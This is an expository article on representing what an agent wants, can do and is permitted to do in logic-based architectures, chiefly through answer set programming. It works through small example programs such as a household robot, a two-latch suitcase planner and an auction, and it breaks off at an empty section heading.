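# Representing desires, capabilities and moral rules in logic-based agent architectures

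## Three questions about an action, and how a logic program answers them

A logic-based agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by drawing conclusions from explicit rules. Someone writes the rules in a formal language, software called a solver works out what follows from them, and the agent acts on the result. Researchers have designed such agents for air-traffic management, asset trading and customer service.

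For any action, the rules can separately determine whether the agent wants to do it, whether the agent can do it, and whether moral rules allow it. "Want" has a technical sense here that does not require feelings. An action is desirable for an agent when the rules mark the action, or a state it brings about, as something for the agent to pursue. An action is executable when its preconditions hold, for instance when the door is open and the robot's gripper is free. Whether the agent may perform the action depends on its moral rules, which classify actions as good, bad or forbidden in given situations.

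In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) answer the three questions separately, though a designer could instead combine them in a single score for each action. Their model computes a set of desirable actions, a set of executable actions and a set of moral actions, then applies an ethical principle, a test that combines the three into a verdict on whether an action is right. They note that an action might be moral "even if it is not desired or feasible", and everyday life has examples of every combination of answers.

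| Wanted? | Possible? | Allowed? | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A thirsty man pours himself a glass of tap water. |
| yes | yes | no | A driver in a hurry eyes an empty parking bay for disabled people. |
| yes | no | yes | A traveller wants to board a train that has already left. |
| yes | no | no | A pupil wants to copy tomorrow's exam paper, which lies in an office she cannot enter. |
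| no | yes | yes | A swimmer could take an ice-cold shower and would rather not. |
| no | yes | no | A guest could pocket the host's silver spoons, but the idea does not appeal to him. |
| no | no | yes | A clerk with bad knees and no love of mountains is free to climb Mont Blanc. |
| no | no | no | A contented shopkeeper has neither the skill nor the wish to forge banknotes. |

Since there is a case for every row, even two of the answers together do not determine the third. For example, we can know that the driver wants the parking bay and could use it without knowing whether she is allowed to.

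The answers can still draw on the same information. In the model of Cointe and colleagues, a moral rule may mention the agent's beliefs and desires as part of the situation, so handing over money could count as generous when the giver wants to help and as a bribe when he wants a contract. Philosophers commonly hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If they are right, moral rules also depend on ability once they include obligations as well as permissions.

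### Facts, rules and answer sets

Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing and solving such rules. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, a tutorial, introduce it with a Sudoku: the programmer states what a correct grid looks like and leaves the search for one to the solver. The smallest unit is an atom, a statement such as `hub(rome)`. A rule has a head and a body, separated by a sign that reads as "if":

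```
connected(X) :- hub(Y), link(Y,X).
```

An airport X is connected if some airport Y is a hub and a link runs from Y to X. The capital letters are variables, and the solver treats the rule as shorthand for every version with names filled in. A rule without a body (the conditions after "if") is a fact. A logic program is a set of such rules, and their order doesn't affect its meaning. (In Prolog, an older logic programming language, reordering the conditions within a rule can make a computation run forever.) Being able to put rules in any order is convenient for an agent with three kinds of them, since an engineer can describe the robot's arm and an ethicist can write the prohibitions without either needing to know where the other's rules appear in the program.

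If a program contains no negation, one can compute its conclusions by hand by starting from the facts and repeatedly adding the head of any rule whose body holds, until nothing new appears. Circular support is not enough to establish a conclusion. If one rule makes an action desirable because it is permitted, and another makes it permitted because it is desirable, neither conclusion follows unless an independent fact establishes one of them.

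Default negation complicates matters. The expression `not b` is true when the program offers no way to derive `b`, but whether it offers a way may itself depend on another `not`. The smallest program with this difficulty has two rules:

```
a :- not b.
b :- not a.
```

To know whether `a` holds one must know whether `b` does, and the other way round. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, published in 1988, found a definition that breaks the circle by guessing and then checking the guess. Take any candidate set of atoms. Delete each rule whose body contains `not x` for some `x` in the candidate, because the guess makes that condition false. From the rules that remain, strike out every `not x`, because the guess makes it true. What is left, called the reduct, has no negation, so the pencil-and-paper method yields exactly one set of conclusions. If that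 set equals the candidate, the candidate is an answer set (the 1988 paper has "stable model"). The two-rule program has four candidates:

| Candidate | Rules left over | Conclusions | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | `a.` and `b.` | {a, b} | no |
| {a} | `a.` | {a} | yes |
| {b} | `b.` | {b} | yes |
| {a, b} | none | { } | no |

So the program has two answer sets. A program containing only the rule `p :- not p.` has none. If we assume `p` is absent, the rule produces it, and if we assume `p` is present, the rule is removed and nothing produces it. Gelfond and Lifschitz described their stable sets, in a phrase from earlier work on the logic of belief, as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold". They also held that their definition gave no meaning to a program with several stable models or none. Answer set programming dropped that restriction and treats each answer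 set as one solution to the problem the program describes.

An agent's designer therefore has to decide what to do when a program has several answer sets. An atom is a cautious consequence of the program if it belongs to all of them, and a brave consequence if it belongs to at least one. In the example, `a` and `b` are both brave consequences, but an agent that acted on both would be using a combination that no answer set contains.

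Many programs do not have this issue. If no atom depends on itself through a `not`, one can sort the program into layers and compute them from the bottom up, so that every `not` refers to a layer already complete. Eiter and colleagues call such programs stratified and report that each has exactly one answer set. The work of solving a stratified program without variables grows only in proportion to its length, but deciding whether an arbitrary variable-free program has an answer set is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

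### Two kinds of "no"

Suppose that an agent stands at a railway crossing and should walk across if no train is coming. Eiter and colleagues, who credit the example to the computer scientist John McCarthy, compare two versions of the rule, here slightly shortened:

```
walk :- at_crossing, not train_approaches.
walk :- at_crossing, -train_approaches.
```

Under the upper rule, the agent walks whenever it cannot derive that a train is approaching, even if it has not looked. Under the lower rule, where the minus sign is explicit negation, the agent walks only if its rules or sensors have established that no train is approaching. With explicit negation, an answer set can contain `p`, `-p` or neither. The terms for the two kinds of negation vary. Eiter and colleagues call the first weak and the second strong, while *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems* (2025), a benchmark study of language models, also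 calls the second "classical".

The two can occur together, and for moral rules the combination is useful. Eiter and colleagues give the standard pattern with birds:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not -flies(X).
```

A bird flies unless the program establishes that it does not, and permission can work the same way. If `permitted(A)` means that the agent may do A, the condition `not -permitted(A)` lets the agent do A unless the program establishes that A is forbidden, while the condition `permitted(A)` lets it do A only if the program establishes that A is allowed. The railway crossing example suggests requiring `permitted(A)` where a gap in the agent's knowledge could lead to someone's death.

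A program that derives both `p` and `-p` has no answer set, but one with two conflicting default rules may have an answer set for each option. Eiter and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses a literature database to query. Its preferred database is down, and the substitute works but is known to be unreliable. One rule has the agent query the substitute unless it can derive that it should not, and another has it avoid unreliable databases unless it can derive that it should query them. The program therefore has two answer sets, one with the query and one without.

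*ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), which sets out the standard language of the ASP solver competitions, defines a query as true if its atom belongs to every answer set. When rules clash outright and the program has no answer sets, every atom meets this definition because no answer set lacks it. An agent that asked a contradictory rule book whether an action was permitted would therefore get a yes for every action, so a designer needs to check that an answer set exists before relying on any answer.

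### Constraints, hard and weak

A constraint is a rule without a head. It adds no conclusions and discards every answer set in which its body holds. Adding `:- a.` to the two-rule program above removes {a} and leaves {b}. Constraints need no new theory, because each one abbreviates a self-defeating rule, like `p :- not p.`, that applies only when the constraint's body is true. A prohibition can also be written as a constraint: `:- do(A), -permitted(A).` discards every answer set in which the agent does something forbidden.

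Weak constraints put a price on a violation instead. In the notation of Calimeri and colleagues they look like this:

```
:~ a. [3@1]
:~ b. [1@1]
```

An answer set that contains `a` has a penalty of 3 and one that contains `b` has a penalty of 1, so the solver chooses {b} over {a}. The number after the @ sign is a level, and the solver compares penalties at higher levels first. If the lower line ended in `[1@2]`, the solver would choose {a}, because it has no penalty at level 2, regardless of its penalty at level 1. A designer can therefore rank one kind of violation absolutely above another by putting them at different levels, or let them trade off against each other by putting them at the same level.

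The solver collects the penalties as a set, so identical entries count only once. The line `:~ harmed(X). [5@1]` therefore adds a penalty of 5 whether the agent's plan harms one person or ten. With `[5@1, X]`, the person's name becomes part of the entry, so each person harmed adds 5.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, criticise the model of Cointe and colleagues because it gives yes-or-no answers, with no degrees of desire, capability or rightfulness. The criticism is fair for that model, but it does not apply to the language in which the model runs. The language's weak constraints can attach a weight to an unfulfilled desire or a broken moral rule, provided someone is willing to choose the numbers.

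### A household robot that does nothing

The following made-up program illustrates the three answers. A household robot has three actions: fetch water, fetch pills and open the safe. Its owner wants the pills and the contents of the safe. A cupboard blocks the safe door, and the robot has an explicit instruction not to fetch the pills.

```
action(fetch_water).
action(fetch_pills).
action(open_safe).

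desirable(fetch_pills).
desirable(open_safe).

blocked(open_safe).
executable(A) :- action(A), not blocked(A).

-permitted(fetch_pills).

do(A) :- desirable(A), executable(A), not -permitted(A).
```

Under the last rule, the agent does A if A is desirable and executable and the program does not derive that A is not permitted. No atom depends on itself through `not`, so the program is stratified and has one answer set, which can be found in three passes.

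The first pass collects the seven facts: three actions, two desirable actions, one blocked action and one prohibition. The second pass determines which actions are executable. Nothing in the program makes `blocked(fetch_water)` or `blocked(fetch_pills)` true, so this pass adds `executable(fetch_water)` and `executable(fetch_pills)` to the set. It does not add `executable(open_safe)`, because `blocked(open_safe)` is a fact and the condition `not blocked(open_safe)` therefore fails.

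The third pass tries the rule for `do` on each action.

- For the water, the rule needs `desirable(fetch_water)`. No fact or rule supplies it.
- For the pills, desirability and executability both hold, but the set contains `-permitted(fetch_pills)`, so the last condition fails.
- For the safe, desirability holds and nothing forbids the action, but `executable(open_safe)` is missing.

The answer set thus consists of the seven facts and the two conclusions about executability. None of these nine entries is a `do` atom. We can check this against the definition by forming the reduct, which omits the rule instances for `executable(open_safe)` and `do(fetch_pills)` and removes the `not` conditions from the others. The facts and the remaining rules yield the same nine entries.

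An observer in the kitchen sees only that the robot is standing still, but the program contains three separate reasons: the water is not wanted, the safe cannot be opened, and the pills are forbidden. Each reason comes from a specific line that is either missing or blocks the action, which later helps explain a refusal. Each also has its own remedy. Adding `desirable(fetch_water)`, with no other change, makes the robot bring water, and deleting the prohibition makes it bring the pills.

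Deleting `blocked(open_safe)` makes the robot open the safe, which the owner may not want. No rule permits the robot to open it, but the rule for `do` treats an action as permitted unless the program can derive that it is forbidden. If the designer had written `permitted(A)` in place of `not -permitted(A)`, the robot would still have done nothing on the original facts, so a test on those facts alone would not have distinguished the two versions. Once somebody moves the cupboard, only the version with `not -permitted(A)` opens the safe.

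The prohibition on the pills shows how exceptions should enter such a program. Suppose that a nurse approves the pills and somebody records this by adding `permitted(fetch_pills)`. The program now contains a statement and its explicit negation, it has no answer set, and the robot loses its conclusions about the water and the safe along with the rest. The better course is to replace the flat prohibition by a default:

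```
-permitted(fetch_pills) :- not nurse_approves.
```

The prohibition stands unless the nurse approves. Adding the fact `nurse_approves` removes the prohibition without creating a contradiction, and the robot fetches the pills. Dyoub and colleagues, who propose ethical rules for customer-service chatbots, chose answer set programming because ethical rules have exceptions, so a logic for them must let new information cancel an old conclusion.

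The rule for `do` has a more serious limit. It selects only the combination with three yeses out of the eight in the first table, so the moral condition can prevent an action but never prompt one. If a patient in the house needs water and the robot has a duty to bring it, the robot still does nothing as long as `desirable(fetch_water)` is missing. The rule also cannot excuse an action that is normally wrong. Cointe and colleagues mention a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad by ordinary moral rules, but some philosophers judge this theft acceptable. The robot's rule cannot reach that verdict while `-permitted(take_apple)` is in the program.

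### Beliefs, desires and intentions

These designs descend most directly from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of agents, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people make and keep plans. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, derive the model's three components from the needs of a system that schedules aircraft landings. Beliefs are the system's information about its surroundings, which it has to store because no single measurement reveals the whole wind field. Desires are its objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway. It may have many objectives at once, and some may conflict. Intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. The system needs them because the world changes while it computes and acts. If it reconsidered everything at each step, it would have no time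 left to act, and if it carried every plan through regardless, it would miss changes that make the plan pointless. Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent in such settings needs all three components. They do not claim that the three are enough, and they report that researchers in sociology and distributed artificial intelligence doubted that they were.

In the BDI model, beliefs and a description of the available actions determine what the agent can do, and desires determine what it wants, but no component specifies what it may or must do. A designer who wants a BDI robot to leave the pills alone therefore has to use a workaround. She can give it a desire to avoid them, but then the prohibition is one more preference competing with the robot's other desires. Or she can delete the plan for fetching them, but then the robot's refusal looks the same as an inability.

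Cointe and colleagues add the missing component as a separate evaluation with its own moral rules. In an article on financial agents, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier build this evaluation into a BDI agent that trades assets according to its stakeholders' moral and ethical preferences. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) instead starts with agents that have ethical values ranked by priority, then adds desires as another kind of motive. It also gives each agent a number called the degree of morality, and the lower this number, the higher the agent's desires rank. The designer still specifies desires and values separately, but the planner uses a single ordered list in which a desire differs from a value only by its position.

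## What the agent can do: preconditions, effects and plans

The household robot could not open the safe because of a fixed fact, `blocked(open_safe)`. But a robot that can push the cupboard aside could then open the safe. Since one action may bring about the preconditions of another, a program has to describe how actions change the world to work out what an agent can do.

### Actions, effects and inertia

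Designers write such descriptions in an action language, a notation for preconditions and effects that they then translate into a logic program. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, a survey, use a language called B, which Gelfond and Lifschitz published ten years after they defined answer sets. One of the survey's examples is a suitcase with two latches, each with its own key. The suitcase is unlocked when both latches are up and locked when either is down. Slightly adapted, four statements about it look like this:

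```
causes(open(L), up(L), {})
executable(open(L), {has_key(L)})
caused({-up(L)}, locked)
initially(up(1))
```

The suitcase has five fluents, properties that actions can change: whether each latch is up, whether the agent has each key, and whether the suitcase is locked. A `causes` statement gives a direct effect. The braces at its end hold conditions and are empty here, so opening a latch always puts it up. An `executable` statement gives a precondition. Here, the agent can open a latch only while it has the key. A `caused` statement gives an indirect effect. Here, a latch being down causes the suitcase to be locked, whichever action put the latch down.

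Under inertia, a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, so the description has no statement that fetching a key leaves the latches unchanged. The agent can open a latch, close it or get its key, which makes six actions for the two latches and thirty pairs of an action and a fluent. In twenty of these pairs the action never affects the fluent, and inertia covers all twenty. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, name seven action languages and report that all of them provide for inertia.

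A state gives every fluent a value and respects the `caused` statements. Because the latches determine whether the suitcase is locked, it has 16 states rather than 32. If the agent performs an executable action a in state s, then s′ is a possible next state when

```
s′ = Cl( E(a,s) ∪ (s ∩ s′) )
```

Here E(a,s) contains the direct effects, s ∩ s′ contains what the two states have in common, and Cl adds the indirect effects. Since s′ appears on both sides, we have to guess it and check the guess, as with an answer set. Suppose latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down, and the agent opens latch 2 with its key. We guess that both latches are now up, the suitcase is unlocked and the keys are where they were. This guess is correct because the direct effect gives us latch 2, s ∩ s′ gives us latch 1 and the keys, and the indirect effects give us "unlocked". A guess in which latch 1 also goes down fails,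 because nothing on the right-hand side produces "latch 1 is down".

The transition diagram of a domain has an arrow from each state to each possible next state, labeled with the action. In the 2016 paper *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, a plan is a path through this diagram from the current state to one where the goal holds.

Some actions can lead from one state to several possible next states. Suppose Anna and Ben are sitting beside a folding table, and only one of them will have room to stay seated once it is unfolded. Unfolding the table can then lead to a state in which Anna stands or one in which Ben does. Son and colleagues call a plan optimistic if it reaches the goal in at least one possible outcome.

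An action may also have no arrow even though its stated precondition holds. Suppose a faulty spring forces latch 2 down whenever latch 1 is up. With latch 1 up and the second key in hand, the agent meets the stated precondition for opening latch 2, but no state can have both latches up. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* defines such an action as not executable because it has no next state. The survey's definition makes it executable, but the survey excludes domains like this one as inconsistent. A designer whose moral rules use a list of executable actions should therefore check that each action has a next state.

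B also describes one action at a time. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) used a language with simultaneous events, including events that no agent performs, to describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same moment.

### A plan in two steps

The translation into answer set programming gives each fluent and action a time step. The program below follows the translation of Son and colleagues, with explicit negation for false fluents. At the start, latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the agent has neither key. The goal is for the suitcase to be unlocked at time 2.

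```
step(0..1).  latch(1..2).
action(open(L))    :- latch(L).
action(close(L))   :- latch(L).
action(get_key(L)) :- latch(L).

holds(up(1),0).  -holds(up(2),0).  holds(locked,0).
-holds(has_key(1),0).  -holds(has_key(2),0).

holds(up(L),I+1)      :- occurs(open(L),I).
-holds(up(L),I+1)     :- occurs(close(L),I).
holds(has_key(L),I+1) :- occurs(get_key(L),I).

holds(locked,I)  :- -holds(up(L),I).
-holds(locked,I) :- holds(up(1),I), holds(up(2),I).

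possible(open(L),I)    :- holds(has_key(L),I).
possible(close(L),I)   :- latch(L), step(I).
possible(get_key(L),I) :- latch(L), step(I).

holds(F,I+1)  :- step(I), holds(F,I), not -holds(F,I+1).
-holds(F,I+1) :- step(I), -holds(F,I), not holds(F,I+1).

1 { occurs(A,I) : action(A) } 1 :- step(I).
:- occurs(A,I), not possible(A,I).
:- not -holds(locked,2).
```

The two rules that begin with `holds(F,I+1)` and `-holds(F,I+1)` express inertia. They follow the same pattern as the flying birds example, so a fluent that is true stays true unless the program derives that it has become false. The line with the braces is a choice rule, which lets the solver pick any action but requires exactly one for each step. The constraints at the end discard answer sets in which an action occurs when its precondition does not hold, or in which the suitcase is not unlocked at time 2.

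With six actions and two steps, the choice rule allows 36 sequences. The constraint on preconditions leaves 18, and the goal leaves one, in which the agent gets key 2 and then opens latch 2.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch 1 up | yes | yes | yes | inertia |
| Agent has key 2 | no | yes | yes | effect of `get_key(2)`, then inertia |
| `open(2)` possible | no | yes | yes | follows from having the key |
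| Latch 2 up | no | no | yes | effect of `open(2)` |
| Suitcase locked | yes | yes | no | indirect effect of the latches |

The agent cannot open latch 2 at time 0 but can at time 1, because it has fetched the key in between. The household robot's single `do` rule would never produce this sequence. If the robot wants the latch open, opening it is desirable but not executable, while getting the key is executable but not desirable, so the robot does nothing. It needs either a planner or rules that make the means to a desired end desirable too.

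If we allow only one step and require the suitcase to be unlocked at time 1, the program has no answer set. This shows that no one-step plan exists, but the agent may still be able to unlock the suitcase in more steps. To establish inability, the designer must rule out every plan up to a length that no shortest plan could exceed. For the suitcase, 15 steps are enough because a shortest path never visits any of the 16 states twice. Thirty independent fluents would give more than a billion states, and in a space that large, a planner's failure to find a plan is usually weak evidence that none exists.

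Son and colleagues write that the core of such a planner takes ten rules and one constraint, compared with possibly thousands of lines in a conventional programming language. The drawback is that the solver must first replace the variables with every possible name. They report that the program fails at this stage on most of the standard test problems with an incompletely known starting state. Programs in the event calculus, an older formalism for reasoning about change, use similar rules for effects and inertia.

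### Skill, opportunity and guarantees

So far "can" has meant either that a precondition holds now or that a plan leads to the goal. A pianist on a train can play the piano in another sense, because she has the skill even though there is no piano. Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, distinguish ability, which is internal to the agent, from opportunity, which lies in the circumstances and is often just the absence of obstacles. An action is practically possible for an agent that has both. In their sense, an agent with an ability succeeds whenever the opportunity arises, so a beginner's lucky shot does not count as ability.

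Van Linder and colleagues' logic, KARO, is named after knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. For each agent, basic action and state, one function returns whether the agent is able to do the action. Another returns the state the action would lead to, or nothing if the agent lacks the opportunity. Ability is harder to define for sequences, because whether an agent is able to do b after a depends on the state that a leads to, and there is no such state if the agent lacks the opportunity for a. Van Linder and colleagues work out two alternative definitions of ability for sequences.

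The suitcase program puts skill and opportunity into one condition. A designer can split them:

```
possible(A,I) :- able(A), opportunity(A,I).
```

Separating ability from opportunity helps whoever has to fix the robot. If `able(open(2))` is missing, the robot may need a better gripper, and if `opportunity(open(2),0)` is missing, someone should look for the key.

Van Linder and colleagues follow the philosopher Anthony Kenny in counting moral capacities among an agent's abilities, along with physical and mental ones. By this definition, a nurse who cannot bring herself to lie to a patient lacks the ability to lie. A designer who wants to separate what an agent can do from what it may do has to leave moral capacities out of `able`. Otherwise a refusal on principle looks like an inability, as it did when the designer of the BDI robot deleted the plan for fetching the pills.

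Publications use "ability" and "capability" in different senses. In *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018), an agent has the "ability" to bring about a fact if it controls that fact and a transition to a state where the fact holds is available. In Jadex's *Chapter 6. Capabilities*, part of the manual for a BDI programming platform, a "capability" is a reusable module of beliefs, goals and plans. Padgham and Lambrix (2000), in *Agent Capabilities*, add capabilities to the formal theory of BDI agents and define a "self-aware" agent, which can revise its goals and intentions when its capabilities change. A robot that loses its gripper could then drop the intention to open the suitcase instead of trying repeatedly.

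The result of an agent's action may depend on what other agents do. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, defines a group as able to ensure an outcome if its members have a joint action that produces the outcome whatever everyone else does, and as unable otherwise. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to one side at the same moment. Neither can ensure that they pass, since the other might pick the same side of the corridor, and neither can ensure that they bump into each other. So one person may be unable to ensure a result even though the other cannot prevent it.

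Wang also distinguishes inability from inaction. A locked door makes a person unable to enter, whether or not she wants to. In the suitcase program, the absence of `occurs(open(2),0)` from an answer set means only that this plan does not open the latch at time 0. The atom `possible(open(2),0)` represents whether the agent could have opened it then.

### Institutional power

At an auction, raising a hand places a bid, and when the auctioneer closes the bidding, the highest bidder acquires a duty to pay. Institutional power is this ability to change people's rights and duties through a recognised act. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2026) describes eFLINT, a language for checking software against laws and contracts that distinguishes institutional power from physical ability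 and from permission.

In their auction example, raising a hand is a physical action, and its conditions limit what the bidder can do. A clause links raising a hand to the institutional action of placing a bid. Conditions on the bid, such as having to exceed all earlier bids on the object, limit what the bidder is permitted to do. If Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob raise their hands in turn and the auctioneer then closes the bidding, Bob owes the minimum price plus four increments.

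In eFLINT, an institutional action that is not permitted still takes effect, but the interpreter records a violation. Van Binsbergen and colleagues chose this rule because people can have a power without permission to use it. For example, an office manager whose employer has told her not to sign large orders might still bind the company by signing one.

The rule has a consequence that a designer could easily miss. In the auction example only an auctioneer is permitted to close the bidding, but the effect does not depend on who does it. If a bidder triggered the action, the interpreter would report a violation and still create the duty to pay. A designer who wants outsiders to lack the power has to restrict the effect itself, for which eFLINT provides a `When` clause. In the notation of B, the restriction belongs in the last braces of a `causes` statement:

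```
causes(close_bidding(X), owes(Bidder), {auctioneer(X), highest(Bidder)})
```

A passer-by can still shout that the auction is over, but no debt follows.

### When a precondition is unknown

The suitcase program gives every fluent a value at the start. Real agents often lack some of these values, and Son and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard puzzle. A package may contain a bomb. Dunking the package in the toilet disarms the bomb, but the agent can do so only if the toilet is not clogged. Flushing unclogs it. The agent does not know whether the toilet is clogged, and the designer can write the precondition in two ways:

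```
possible(dunk,I) :- step(I), not holds(clogged,I).
possible(dunk,I) :- step(I), -holds(clogged,I).
```

The upper rule uses default negation. It treats dunking as possible straight away, because the program cannot derive that the toilet is clogged. This risks overconfidence, since the agent may skip the flush and find that it cannot dunk the package. The lower rule uses explicit negation and treats dunking as possible only after a flush, which risks needless inaction. If the toilet had no working flush, the agent would not dunk the package even if the bowl was clear, and the bomb would stay live.

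A designer can make this choice without noticing. An `executable` statement in B lists what must be true for an action, and Son and colleagues translate it into a rule that requires proof of those conditions. The action language in *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) instead uses statements of the form "impossible A if B", which list what prevents an action. The two forms can express the same precondition when every fluent has a value. But if `clogged` has no value, a constraint that only rules out dunking into a clogged toilet lets the agent dunk.

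It also matters what the answer is for. On the principle that "ought" implies "can", inability is an excuse. Suppose that the agent has a duty to disarm the bomb and that a rule excuses it whenever `possible(dunk,I)` is missing. Under explicit negation, which seemed the careful choice, ignorance is now enough for an excuse, and an agent that never inspects the toilet never has to act. The remedy is to require proof of inability as well:

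```
-possible(dunk,I) :- holds(clogged,I).
```

The agent then acts only if the program derives `possible(dunk,I)` and has an excuse only if the program derives `-possible(dunk,I)`. If the program derives neither, the agent should find out more or look for a plan that works either way.

Flushing and then dunking is such a plan. The package may be armed or not and the toilet clogged or not, so there are four possible starting states. Dunking alone fails in two, while flushing first works in all four. Son and colleagues call such a plan secure. One planner they describe, dlv<sup>K</sup>, first finds an optimistic plan, for which the solver can assign the unknown fluents whatever values make the plan work. It then holds this plan fixed and runs a second program that searches for a starting state in which the plan fails. If the second program has no answer set, the plan is secure.

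This search takes a lot of computation, so other planners work only with what they can derive from the known fluents. They avoid the second program but miss some plans. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp if a switch is up and also if it is down. Pressing the button works whatever the switch's position, but CPASP, a planner of this type, cannot solve a problem with this structure because it does not reason by cases. Tu and colleagues, who developed CPASP, identified conditions under which its method misses no plans and found that most standard test problems meet them.

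Sometimes the agent could reach its goal but does not know how. In another example from the survey, a security robot must make sure that a window is locked after 9 p.m. The robot knows that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked. Either flipping the lock or leaving it alone will succeed, but no fixed sequence of actions works in both cases. The robot needs a sensing action, which changes what it knows without changing the world. It can then follow a conditional plan, which is to check the window and flip the lock only if the window is unlocked. As Singh points out in his work on know-how, an agent can carry out a conditional plan only if it knows whether the condition is true.

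In eFLINT, the designer decides for each type of fact how the interpreter treats unknown facts. If the type is closed, the interpreter counts them as false. If it is open, the interpreter stops and requests the missing value, so a person or another program can supply it before the evaluation continues. A newer interpreter, which translates eFLINT into answer set programming and is usually faster, does not yet support open types, so its users have to supply the missing facts before the solver runs.

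## What the agent wants: desires, goals and intentions

The household robot's program listed the actions its owner wanted, such as `desirable(open_safe)`. But owners usually care about results. This owner wants the pills beside the bed and would be just as happy if a neighbour brought them. If the designer lists the desired results instead, the program can work out which actions are desirable, including some the owner never thought of.

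### Wanting an action and wanting a state

In *What is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre call a desire about the agent's own decisions a desire-to-do and a desire about the world a desire-to-be. For example, a woman who loves dancing has a desire-to-do. If she also wants dry laundry, that is a desire-to-be, because she doesn't mind whether she dries it herself or leaves it to the wind.

A designer can turn a desire to do something into a desire to be in a certain state. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, give the example of a desire to drink coffee, which becomes a desire to be in a state where one has just drunk coffee. If any cup in the past counts, yesterday's cup satisfies the desire forever. But if the agent must have just done the thing, an author who wants to see his family and finish a paper seems to need to do both at once. A program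 with time steps can avoid both problems by requiring each activity to occur at some step after the desire arises.

*Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* has a rule that derives desirable actions from wanted states. *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* (2022) uses it to pick out, from the actions that an observer has seen, those that count as desired. In answer set programming it looks like this:

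```
desirable(A) :- adds(A,F), wanted(F), not spoiled(A).
spoiled(A)   :- adds(A,F), unwanted(F).
spoiled(A)   :- removes(A,F), wanted(F).
```

Here `adds(A,F)` means that F becomes true immediately after A, and `removes(A,F)` means that F stops being true. So an action is desirable if it produces a wanted state, produces no unwanted state and ends no wanted state. Suppose the agent wants a warm room and clean air. Lighting the fire warms the room but pollutes the air, so it is not desirable. Switching on the electric heater is desirable because it warms the room without polluting the air.

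These rules do not mention executability, so switching on the heater remains desirable even if its switch is in a locked cupboard. The model of Cointe and colleagues also keeps desirability independent of executability. Its function for finding desirable actions takes the agent's desires and the action descriptions as input, while its function for finding executable actions takes the agent's beliefs and the same descriptions. If the designer added `executable(A)` to the first rule above, the agent would no longer desire to switch on the heater when the cupboard was locked, so it would have no reason to look for the key.

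As with the suitcase, the agent also needs a rule that makes it fetch the key. An obvious candidate makes the preconditions of a desirable action wanted as well:

```
wanted(P) :- desirable(A), needs(A,P).
```

This can wreck the program. Suppose the agent wants a train ticket, and buying one needs money and uses it up. If buying the ticket is desirable, the money becomes wanted, so buying ends a wanted state and is not desirable after all. But if buying is not desirable, nothing makes the money wanted, and buying is desirable again. The program has no answer set, for the same reason as `p :- not p.` It is safer to keep means apart from ends:

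```
means(P)     :- desirable(A), needs(A,P).
desirable(A) :- adds(A,P), means(P), not spoiled(A).
```

The rules for `spoiled` still depend only on what the agent wants for its own sake, so the agent can spend its money on the ticket and also has a reason to fetch the key.

### Desires that depend on the situation

Many desires hold only in certain circumstances, and even then with exceptions. In an example from *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015), Alice likes to visit John on Saturdays, but there is no point in going if he is away. A default rule expresses this:

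```
desirable(visit_john)  :- saturday, not -desirable(visit_john).
-desirable(visit_john) :- away(john).
```

On a Saturday, Alice wants to visit John unless the program derives that she does not want to. When she learns that he is away, the desire disappears without a change to the first rule. She could still walk to his house, so his absence affects what she wants rather than what she can do. The paper's own notation lists alternatives after the condition, as in "on Saturdays Alice would visit John, or else visit her parents, or else watch a film".

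Desires may also conflict. An agent can want to be at a party and also want to be at home, and one answer set can contain both `wanted(at_party)` and `wanted(at_home)`. The same holds for `wanted(open)` and `wanted(closed)`, even though a door cannot be both. Only `wanted(open)` together with `-wanted(open)` is a contradiction, because the agent would then both want and not want the door open.

Dignum and colleagues discuss logics in which an agent with inconsistent desires would desire everything. One alternative they consider is to store desires as an explicit set of formulas, much as the `wanted` atoms do. But then two descriptions of the same state count as two desires unless the designer links them, so an agent that wants the suitcase unlocked does not automatically want both latches up.

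A known problem with default rules for desires is that they can produce wishful thinking. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) gives the example of an agent that wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if the café has it. If the designer writes both as default rules and puts their conclusions in one set, the desire adds "have decaf" and the belief then adds "decaf is available", although the agent has not asked anyone. An answer set program avoids this if `wanted(decaf)` and `holds(decaf)` are different atoms and no rules derive the second from the first.

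Pandžić and colleagues argue more generally that default rules suit reactions to observed facts, whereas an agent with a purpose reasons backwards from that purpose to what it requires. For example, to have decaf, the agent needs decaf to be available. They therefore add a second kind of rule for this backward reasoning. The `means` rule above partly captures this reasoning, since it marks the availability of decaf as something the agent needs without concluding that the café has any.

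### Going to the dentist without wanting the pain

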